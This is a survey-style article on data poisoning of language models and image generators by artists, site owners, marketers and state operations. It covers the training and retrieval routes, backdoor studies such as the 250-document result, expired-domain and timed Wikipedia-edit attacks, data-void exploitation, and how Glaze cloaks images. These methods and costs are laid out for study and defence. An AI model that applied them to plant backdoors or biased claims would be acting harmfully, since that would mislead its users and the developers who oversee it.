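# Poisoning by motivated data suppliers: artists' cloaking tools, generative engine optimization and state influence operations

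## Who supplies manipulated data and how it reaches AI systems

Data poisoning means placing content in an AI system's data to make the system behave as the content's supplier wants, or to make it work worse. The developers of large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and of image generators gather much of their training material from the public web, and many chatbots also search the web while they answer. Anyone who publishes online can therefore supply data to these systems, usually without intending to. Motivated suppliers do so deliberately. For example, an illustrator might alter image files before posting them, or a company might fill forums with praise of its own mattresses in the hope that a chatbot will repeat it.

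Security specialists often define the term more narrowly. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, uses "data poisoning" only for attacks that insert or modify training samples. It treats control over web pages that a model reads at run time as a separate capability. The wider sense suits the open web better, because one published page can affect a model both through training and at run time, and its author may not care which of the two works.

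A supplier on the open web is in a much weaker position than an intruder, but leaves no break-in for anyone to detect. Someone who breaks into a developer's storage can edit the dataset directly and knows exactly what changed. The open-web supplier controls only their own pages, posts and images, and has to wait for the developer's software to collect them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied text that strangers post in public comment sections and called this kind of influence "indirect and probabilistic". Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, similarly assumed that a publisher trying to influence AI search could register accounts and post like anybody else, but had no access to the search index, the ranking or the model.

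### The training route

The training route starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages. Many developers begin from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Software extracts the main text of each page, discarding menus and other boilerplate, and removes repeated documents. Filters then remove unwanted pages. Graf and colleagues examined the pipeline for Dolma 3, an openly documented training collection. In that pipeline, simple rules remove blocked addresses, very short documents, repetitive text and pages with too many symbols. A language classifier keeps pages that it rates as more than 65% likely to be English. A second classifier scores quality, with a threshold that varies by topic.

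The developer samples a mixture from the remaining data and trains the model on it. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A single document changes these weights very slightly.

Image generators learn from pictures with captions. Publishers of image datasets often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures, and each developer downloads its own copies. A supplier can buy an expired domain that is on the list and put different files there. The supplier can then be fairly sure that developers will collect those files, because the dataset already points to the address. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of reaching 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million images, at about $60.

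### The retrieval route

On the retrieval route, manipulated content affects only the answer that a search-connected assistant is writing at that moment, and the model's weights don't change. The assistant first rewrites the user's question into search queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher asking about cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", followed by narrower ones. A search engine returns candidate pages from its index, a reranking program scores them again, and the system keeps a few as sources, which the model uses to write its answer.

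Site owners decide whether to admit OpenAI's search crawler. Their pages are eligible for placement only if they do, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee placement. Site owners also never see the rewritten queries, which matter a great deal. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected answers to commercial questions for 90 days, then replayed the questions to expose the search step. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Among pages of the same website, which pages the search retrieved explained 32% of the variation in citations, while the pages' measured properties explained 2.8%.

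The same replay shows that when a chatbot repeats a planted claim, an observer can't tell from the answer alone whether the claim came from training data or a retrieved page. No retrieved page supported 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions, and Chen and Koudas attribute these mentions to what the model had learned in training. ChatGPT also wrote familiar brand names into its own search queries, so training can influence which pages it retrieves. Chen and Koudas tested a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and the share of unsupported mentions may differ in larger ones.

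### How long an effect lasts

When manipulated data affects a model's weights, the effect lasts as long as the model stays in service, even if the supplier deletes the page the day after the crawl. The developer has no simple way to remove the effect and may have to retrain the model from scratch. The old text also stays in the crawl archive, where the developer of the next model may collect it again.

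Later training can weaken the effect of manipulated data. Graf and colleagues trained small models on web text in which one token (word fragment) in a thousand came from comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The share of test items on which their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) preferred the favoured name rose by 19.0 percentage points, but 2.6 points of that increase remained after ordinary fine-tuning on chat and safety examples. Backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, seem harder to remove. NIST cites research in which they persisted through fine-tuning and through additional safety training.

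Retrieval effects appear and fade faster. When Liu and colleagues published test articles on platforms that AI search systems often cite, the first citations took between 24 hours and a little over five days to appear. They deleted the articles after day 11, but several systems still cited them on days 12 to 15, probably from caches or stale indexes. Pages that stay online lose citations too. Chen and Koudas compared ChatGPT citations across two-week windows. Windows two weeks apart shared 40% of the variation between pages of a website, while windows ten weeks apart shared 14%. A supplier who relies on search therefore has to keep publishing, which may be one reason the companies that sell this service tend to sell subscriptions.

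### Four kinds of supplier

| Supplier | Goal | Budget | Scale | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | Prevent or spoil unauthorised training on their work | Free tools and some computing time | One portfolio each; a broad effect needs many artists | Viewers should not notice the change, but the practice can be public |
| Protesting site owners | Drive crawlers away or make their haul worthless | Hosting costs | One site, though software can generate pages without end | The crawler's operator should not recognise the trap |
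| Marketers | Recommendations and sales | Entry prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month, in the survey by Liu and colleagues | Posts across many outside platforms | The posts should not look like advertising |
| States | Spread of a political account of events | Public money, with no need for a profit | Mass publication, often in many languages | The text is public; the sponsor often is not |

These groups differ most in whether they benefit when a developer notices and excludes their data. An artist succeeds if the developer drops their pictures from the training set, and a site owner succeeds if traps keep crawlers away. Both can therefore advertise their methods, and the advertising alone may deter some scraping. A marketer or a state operation, such as the pro-Russian Pravda network of news sites, fails if its material is excluded, so that material has to pass for ordinary publishing.

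Marketers call their version generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing or placing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of it may be harmless. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, say that applying GEO to a merchant's products is not inherently harmful, and a shop that rewrites a vague product page with accurate measurements arguably helps everyone. They object that the promotion is not labeled. Search engines mark sponsored results, but promotion that enters an AI answer through a retrieved blog post or forum comment appears as evidence.

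### Four aims

Suppliers also differ in what they try to do to the system. Some try to make a model worse overall, which NIST classes as an availability attack. A narrower attack corrupts one concept, so that an image generator asked for a dog draws something else while the rest of its output looks normal. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. Promotion biases the system towards one claim or product but otherwise leaves it working normally.

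Artists and site owners mostly try to damage models, either generally or on a particular concept, while marketers and states mostly try to promote something. None of them has much obvious use for a backdoor. The best-known result on how much poisoned data an attack needs, that 250 documents can be enough, concerns backdoors and so may not apply to these groups.

A supplier's aim also affects whether the content survives. Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues paraphrased several kinds of poison this way, strings meant to make a model produce nonsense lost their signal, but about two thirds of the claims meant to shift a model's beliefs kept their meaning. Promotional content looks like ordinary prose, so its claims are preserved when it is paraphrased.

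### Success as a product of probabilities

On either route the content has to pass every stage, so the chance of success is a product:

P(effect) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved, if indexed) × P(selected, if retrieved) × P(used, if selected)

Suppose a page has a 0.8 chance of entering the search index, a 0.5 chance of appearing in the results for a relevant question, a 0.3 chance of being selected as a source and a 0.4 chance of being used in the answer, each after passing the previous stage. Multiplying these chances gives 0.048, so the page affects 4.8% of answers to that question. Perfect indexing would raise the figure only to 6%, while perfect selection would raise it to 16%, so a sensible supplier works first on selection, the weakest stage.

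A page that fails at any stage does not reach the answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, published one page on each of 56 invented topics and asked three assistants about them. They put 15 of the pages on new sites that they did not submit to any search engine, and none of those pages appeared in an answer. The other pages appeared in 42.3% of answers. Later stages can also exclude most pages. In a separate sample of hard research questions, the same team found that ChatGPT cited 229 of the pages it retrieved and left 9,358 uncited.

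A citation does not prove that an answer used the cited article's content. Liu and colleagues put distinctive names, phrases or numbers in their articles as markers so that they could trace their reuse. Over one week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles, and 7.5% contained a marker.

Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attempt to plant a comment on a web page would get it into training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13% per page. To get 250 documents into a training set, a supplier would need to try somewhere between 100,000 and a million pages, which could be done with automated posting. The estimated rate for advertisements was zero, because their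 text is missing from the static page copies that Common Crawl saves.

The 0.13% figure is for a page picked at random, and the odds are nearer 4% for a supplier who visits only pages with comment sections. The filters also rejected most documents with their natural comments, passing only 7.2%, so they were not detecting the poison specifically. The real odds could be lower, however, because every page in the sample was already in the crawl and the experiment only simulated the posting, which real sites' defences against automation might block.

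The formula simplifies search, because the assistant may not search at all and can name a brand from memory. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, looked at 80 real requests to ChatGPT and saw searches for 18 of the 23 commercial ones but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. To account for memory, Tannenbaum adds a term for prior knowledge to the product. In a larger set of answers, ChatGPT named a brand 2.8% of the time when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search, and 49.0% of the time when it cited the brand's website without having searched for the brand by name. Strong brands are probably more likely to be both cited and named, which inflates the gap, but it was still about 40 percentage points across repeated runs of the same question. Tannenbaum works for a company that sells AI visibility, and the sample of 80 requests is small.

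### Data voids

A supplier has much better odds where it has no competition. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) used the term "data void" for search terms for which relevant material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. They were writing about ordinary search engines, but the idea also applies to assistants that search.

Guerra and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional supplement called Ulvexa. The seller picks a name that appears nowhere online, publishes a few pages about the product and then praises it in a forum for parents. When a parent asks a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for a child, the search query will almost certainly contain the name, and the only matching pages come from the seller. Those pages pass almost automatically through retrieval and selection, the two stages at which a page normally loses to its rivals. On a results page, the parent might have noticed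 how few and odd the results were, but the chatbot's fluent answer hides this.

The tactic depends on the name, because a parent who asks more generally which supplements are safe for children leads the assistant to thousands of pages, only a few of them the seller's. Suppliers can therefore exploit voids much more easily for new products, coined phrases and breaking news than for questions that many reliable sources already answer. Something similar may be true of training data. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a supplier could more easily saturate the web text of a language that has little of it. Golebiewski and boyd argue that deleting the bad pages does not close a void, because new ones can replace them until somebody publishes something better.

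## How much manipulated data it takes to change a trained model

Until 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poison in a training set as a share of the whole. If an attack needs a fixed share, developers of large models have some protection, because the number of documents an attacker needs grows with the training set. For example, an attack that needs 0.1% of a trillion-token training set needs a billion tokens, or a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, which is more than an illustrator or a mattress company could publish. If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set gives no protection and may even help the supplier, because a developer who collects more pages is more likely to collect the poisoned ones.

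### The 250-document experiment

The best evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data and ran every combination three times.

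The poisoned documents taught models a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test whether a model had learned the backdoor, the researchers compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and in this experiment the output was already visibly broken when perplexity rose by 50.

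The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in small and large models, after they had processed about the same number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

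For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion training tokens. The share differed by a factor of more than 20 between the two models, but the results differed little.

One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that, among 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones picked up harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of bad data. But model size can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues kept the model size fixed and varied the amount of clean data fourfold.

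The researchers found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German after three Latin words. They added it to a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters at poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. Fine-tuning gave similar results. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

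The main experiment ended with pretraining, the long first phase on web text, so it did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a smaller test of the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned model on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. This was a demanding test of whether the backdoor would persist, because the new examples directly contradicted the poison. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have no reason to include them.

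Nobody appears to have published a replication at a larger scale. The closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), used smaller models but a harder behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues tried to get a model that operates a computer to run an attacker's command. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of the data produced the behaviour, which survived later training and occurred more often in larger models. All three sizes had the same data and poison, so this difference comes from model size alone.

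They also tried 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, though these were short and totalled about 500,000 tokens. In a single run, with 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest model produced the command at least once on only 1.4% of prompts. The number 250 therefore seems specific to a very simple behaviour, and harder ones probably need more documents.

### Results stated as shares

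In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues had earlier trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data that was 0.1% poisoned. They tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat a private prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and was meant to change the model's answers for everyone, for example by making it prefer HP printers to Epson or claim that California is larger than Texas.

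The researchers then gave the models standard chatbot training. Every effect remained measurable except compliance with harmful requests, which the safety examples overwrote. They tested lower poisoning rates only for gibberish, for which 0.001% was still enough.

These results fit a fixed count as well as they fit a fixed share, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens. At that size, 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens and 0.001% always meant one million. The two gibberish experiments roughly agree when measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at one million tokens but not at 100,000, while Souly and colleagues succeeded at 420,000 and failed at 168,000. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after chatbot training.

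Medical misinformation is closer to what a marketer or a state might want to spread. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, the main result quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. A language model wrote the 2,000 articles of misinformation for $5. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the attack.

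The team also estimated the cost of poisoning a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which was trained on two trillion tokens. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* gives their figure as 40,000 articles for under $100. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much training data, which assumes that the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles instead, the original 2,000 might be enough. Either way, writing the articles is cheap, and the hard part is getting them into the training set.

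The table lists the smallest amounts of manipulated data reported to have an effect, converted into tokens. It includes the brand experiment in which Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one company over a rival.

| Study | Behaviour | Smallest amount with an effect | In tokens | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | 420,000 | Perplexity up by more than 200 |
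| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | 1 million | Clear, and still present after chatbot training |
| Hu and colleagues | Harmful command after a trigger | 0.0005% | 500,000 | 1.4% of prompts, in one run |
| Zhang and colleagues | Preference for a product or a false fact | 0.1%, the only rate tried | 100 million | Consistent bias after chatbot training |
| Alber and colleagues | Vaccine misinformation | 0.001% | 1 million | 4.8% more harmful content |
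| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand | 0.001% | 26,000 to 520,000 | 3.0 to 11.2 percentage points before fine-tuning |

Shifting a model's beliefs at all does not clearly take more poisoned tokens than installing a backdoor. But small doses shift beliefs only slightly, whereas the gibberish backdoor replaces the model's normal output with gibberish.

### Why a trigger is easier to teach than a belief

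If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else on the web, the attacker supplies every training example of it, and no other text contradicts what the model learns from those examples. But an attacker who plants a false claim about vaccines has to outweigh all the accurate text about vaccines.

A crude formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose *p* poisoned passages make a false claim, *h* honest passages address the same point correctly, and the model simply reproduces the proportions in its data. Then:

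P(false claim) = p / (p + h)

For a unique trigger, *h* is zero and the result is 100%, however large the rest of the training set is. With 250 poisoned passages against 200,000 honest ones, the result is 0.12%, and a supplier who wanted 10% would need about 22,000 poisoned passages. With 50 honest passages on the subject, 250 poisoned ones would give 83%.

The formula would also explain why both sides of the dispute are partly right. When a developer collects ten times as much text, the number of honest passages about vaccines also grows roughly tenfold, so a supplier needs ten times as much poison to keep the same effect. But there are still no honest passages about a unique trigger, so the original amount of poison is enough. The effect on a model's beliefs would then depend on the poison's share of the text on one topic, which can be high even when its share of the whole training set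 is tiny. Nightshade, a tool that poisons images, relies on a similar idea to attack a single concept with around 100 pictures.

Some topics have far more text about them than others. According to Kowatek, the 60 medical topics studied by Alber and colleagues average well over 200,000 mentions each in The Pile. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* shows that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most frequent, while names of specific medicines are among the rarest. Two thousand false articles would therefore make up a far larger share of the text about a rarely mentioned drug than of the text about strokes.

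The vaccine result fits this explanation loosely, since a modest number of articles on a widely discussed subject produced a modest effect. But the effect did not shrink in proportion to the amount of misinformation. According to Kowatek, over 10% of answers contained wrong information when misinformation made up 0.01% of the data, and over 7% were harmful when it made up 0.001%. A clean model would presumably make some of these errors too, which would hide part of the difference between the two amounts.

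The brand experiment fits less well. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more poisoned tokens for a larger model. This makes it possible to compare models that saw similar amounts of poison at very different shares:

| Model | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
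| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The number of poisoned examples predicts the shift much better than their share of the training data does, even though this poison had no trigger. The larger model had trained on about eleven times as much ordinary text, which should have weakened the effect if the formula were right. Perhaps few web pages compare Citroën directly with Renault, so neither training set contained much text to counteract the poison. Larger models may also learn more from each example, as they seem to do with backdoors. Nobody has yet tested this directly by keeping the poison and the model fixed and varying only the amount of honest text on the topic.

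For a marketer, the later training may matter more than the amount of poison. After ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) shifted by between 2.3 and 3.3 points at all three poison rates, although the highest rate supplied a hundred times as much poison as the lowest. The effect after fine-tuning also depended on the format of the text. Examples without question and answer labels shifted the pretrained model by 18.2 points, nearly as much as labelled ones, but left no positive effect after fine-tuning.

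The bias that Zhang and colleagues planted seems to have lasted better than the one Graf and colleagues planted, even though they used less data per comparison. Zhang and colleagues divided at most 100 million tokens among at least 50 comparisons, while Graf and colleagues used about 52 million tokens on a single pair of brands in their largest model. Differences in the fine-tuning data might explain the result, but neither study tested this.

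Suppliers who want to make a model worse in general have the weakest position, because their poison competes with the entire training set. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when random poison makes up a share ε of its training data. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

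Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the measurements, and both changed with model size and during training. If a supplier has a fixed amount of poison, ε falls as the training set grows. If *a* were 1, a training set ten times larger would reduce the damage tenfold, and if *a* were 2, a hundredfold.

A simple argument suggests that *a* should be 2, because near the best setting of the weights, a little poison moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and the error grows with the square of that movement. The measured exponents, however, were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues reproduce such exponents in a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Under any positive exponent, a fixed number of junk pages does less damage to a model trained on more data, so the 250-document result is little reason for a site owner to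 expect random text to ruin models.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found fine-tuning setups in which clean data strengthened poison. Both sides of the dispute over counts and shares assume that clean data either weakens poison or has no effect on it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 examples containing no German words. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these examples, it never answered ordinary questions in German.

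Next they added 100,000 clean number lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training for more steps on the poison alone didn't have this effect. Even 20 times as much poison, without the clean lists, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

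The proposed explanation is that clean examples show the model what to associate with the hidden trait. In the poisoned set, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (Michael) always occur together. Let *w*(task) and *w*(trigger) stand for how strongly the model connects each of them with German. The poison alone requires only that

w(task) + w(trigger) = 1

and training tends to put most of the weight on the task. The test questions had nothing to do with number lists, so German did not appear. The clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which pushes *w*(task) towards 0 and leaves *w*(trigger) near 1. The name then brings out German in any conversation.

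This also happens with data that another model did not write. Clarke and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asks for a bird species and the answer is one of 208 obsolete American names from an 1838 book. When the prompt mentioned Michael, the resulting model answered in a 19th-century persona 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised that rate to 71.9%.

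The share of poisoned examples still matters in these experiments, but the effect does not always grow with it. In a training set of fixed size, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. The number of poisoned examples also matters, since too few had little effect however much clean data surrounded them. The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned examples, since unrelated instructions weakened the effect.

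The fixed-count results in fine-tuning are consistent with this. When Souly and colleagues taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they always included an equal number of harmful requests without the trigger, each paired with a refusal. Every run therefore contained the contrast that Clarke and colleagues describe, and only the amount of unrelated data varied.

Another fine-tuning study, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, found that the share of poisoned examples in the training data determined the outcome. In one version, the poison makes a model express love of Catholicism when a prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. On its own, this comparison shows only that doubling both amounts did not help, but it is another case in which the number of poisoned examples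 did not determine the result.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining on web text. A large web crawl contains clean text of almost every kind, so it might supply the contrast automatically. This could partly explain why backdoors work even when poisoned data makes up such a tiny share of the training data, but this is a guess.

### Getting the poison into a training set

In most of these experiments, the researchers added the poisoned data to the training set themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider could do this for little money.

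"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" is the source of the $60 estimate for controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M through expired domains. Even new datasets are vulnerable, because some domains expire while the list of image addresses is being compiled. When COYO-700M, a list of 747 million images, came out in August 2022, domains covering 0.1% of the images were already on sale for less than $1,000 in total. The researchers bought a few domains from each of ten datasets and served no files from them. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

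To see what an attacker could achieve, researchers replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M (0.00025% of the dataset) and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture in 60% of cases.

An attacker could poison training data through Wikipedia without buying anything. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots instead of the live site. Wikipedia's software saved articles in a fixed order, starting on known dates, so an attacker could predict to the minute when it would reach a given page. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. By a conservative estimate, an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. Zhang and colleagues multiplied this by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of one training collection and got about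 0.27% of the data, more than twice the 0.1% in their own experiments.

Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six adopted their recommended check, which compares a digital fingerprint of each downloaded file with that of the original. The team also added support for such checks to the most popular download program and told Wikipedia about the timing problem. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no fingerprints. The team looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset and found none.

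Wikipedia's place in training data has also changed. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the recent collection that Graf and colleagues examined. An attacker who altered 6.5% of those would change about 0.004% of the collection. The 0.067% figure is not strictly comparable with the older 4.3%, because the older figure counts tokens and developers often repeat Wikipedia text during training. Timed edits alone probably can't supply 0.1% of such a collection, but they could easily supply 250 documents, since English Wikipedia has millions of articles.

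## How Glaze and Nightshade alter images

Crawlers already collect the pictures that artists post online, so artists can try to disrupt image generators by altering their own pictures before posting them. Glaze and Nightshade, two free programs from the University of Chicago, add changes, called perturbations, that are small enough that viewers should hardly notice them. Glaze is designed to stop people from training a model to copy one artist's style. Nightshade is designed to corrupt how a general-purpose model depicts a concept, such as dogs, for everyone who uses the model.

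### How a generator learns a style

Most image generators work with compressed versions of pictures rather than pixels. A feature extractor converts each captioned training picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called its features, which keep most of what is needed to redraw the picture, including objects, positions, colours and style. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes training as a matching task. The extractor Φ turns a picture *x* into features Φ(*x*), the generator G predicts features G(*s*) from the caption *s*, and training adjusts G until the two agree. After training, G turns a user's prompt into features, and a decoder turns these into a picture.

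Stable Diffusion, the open model that most of these experiments use, is a diffusion model. During training, software mixes random noise into the features of a picture, and the model has to predict that noise with the caption as a hint. Training reduces the error

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise, z_t the noisy features at noise level *t*, *c* the caption and ε_θ the model's prediction. To draw something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

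A user can often imitate a famous painter just by putting the painter's name in the prompt, because the training data contains many pictures with that name in the caption. To imitate a less famous artist, the user fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on that artist's pictures, with the artist's name added to each caption. In 2023 this took about 20 pictures and 18 minutes on an old consumer graphics card. A Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American illustrator Hollie Mengert and released it for free. One picture can now be enough, according to *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026).

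### How Glaze computes a cloak

The Glaze team first tried programs designed to fool face recognition, but these failed even with highly visible perturbations. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, so a small perturbation can change the result. An image generator's features describe everything in the picture, so a perturbation that targets all of them at once mostly affects those that describe shapes and positions, which the artist doesn't need to hide. Glaze has to target style alone, but nobody knows which features encode it.

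Glaze avoids this problem by making a second version of a picture, such as an illustrator's pale watercolour of a harbour, that differs from the original only in style.

1. Glaze picks a target style. It averages the features of a few pictures in each candidate style and measures how far each average lies from that of the illustrator's own work. It then chooses at random among candidates between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. A style that is too close would be useless, since few viewers would notice if copies of an impressionist came out as Fauvist.
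2. An image model repaints the harbour in the target style, say as an oil painting by Van Gogh. The boats stay where they were.
3. Glaze searches for a perturbation of the original watercolour that brings its features close to those of the repainted version.

The illustrator posts the perturbed watercolour and never publishes the repainted one. In the third step, Glaze minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α × max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

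The symbols mean:

- *x* is the original picture and δ the perturbation, so *x* + δ is the file that the artist posts.
- *T* is the target style, and Ω(*x*, *T*) is the picture repainted in that style.
- Φ is the feature extractor, so the first term is the squared distance between the two sets of features.
- LPIPS is a measure of how much a change alters a picture's appearance to people, and *p* is the limit on it.
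- α sets how heavily Glaze penalises a perturbation that goes over the limit.

With *p* at 0.05, a perturbation that scores 0.04 adds nothing to the total, while one that scores 0.06 adds 0.01 × α. The program computes which small change to each pixel would lower the total, makes the changes, and repeats this 500 times. In the original tests, this took 1.2 minutes per picture on a graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor.

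The features don't have to move all the way to the target. Shan and colleagues argue that a generator can draw any blend of two styles, so even a partial shift produces a visibly wrong mixture, such as thick Van Gogh brushstrokes in a realistic portrait. The shift may well be partial. In *VOID*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 24 protection methods, including Glaze, and found that the features of protected pictures stayed closer to the original than to the target.

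### What the Glaze study measured

Four working artists each gave the team between 26 and 34 unpublished pictures, and the team added works by 195 historical painters from the WikiArt collection. For each artist, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest version, or DALL·E-mega, an open imitation of OpenAI's first image generator. More than 1,000 members of the artist community took the surveys. Raters saw four originals next to four imitations and judged how well the protection had worked on a five-point scale. The table gives the share of ratings that were "successful" or "very successful".

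| Test | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, working artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, historical painters | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega, working artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| Scenario.gg, a commercial copying service, working artists | 6.2% | 92.5% |
| Copyist's model uses a different feature extractor | – | over 90% |
| Only a quarter of the artist's pictures protected | – | 87.2% |

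An automatic check gave results consistent with the raters' judgments. A separate image classifier predicted the genre of each imitation. For the working artists, with Stable Diffusion, the artist's true genre was missing from the classifier's top three predictions for 96% of the imitations with Glaze and about 2% without it.

The human ratings count protection as successful whether an imitation has the wrong style or is simply a bad image. For DALL·E-mega, almost a third of the ratings counted as successful protection even when no protection had been applied, apparently because the model drew so poorly. This is less of a problem for the Stable Diffusion results, since raters found those imitations convincing until Glaze was applied.

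At a perturbation limit of 0.05, over 92% of artists said they would post the altered picture in place of the original. About a third said they would still do so at 0.2, where anyone can see the perturbation, though raising the limit that far added less than three percentage points to the success rate. The team also tested several countermeasures, but removal tools published since then, such as LightShed, are a harder test.

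### Why Nightshade needs few pictures

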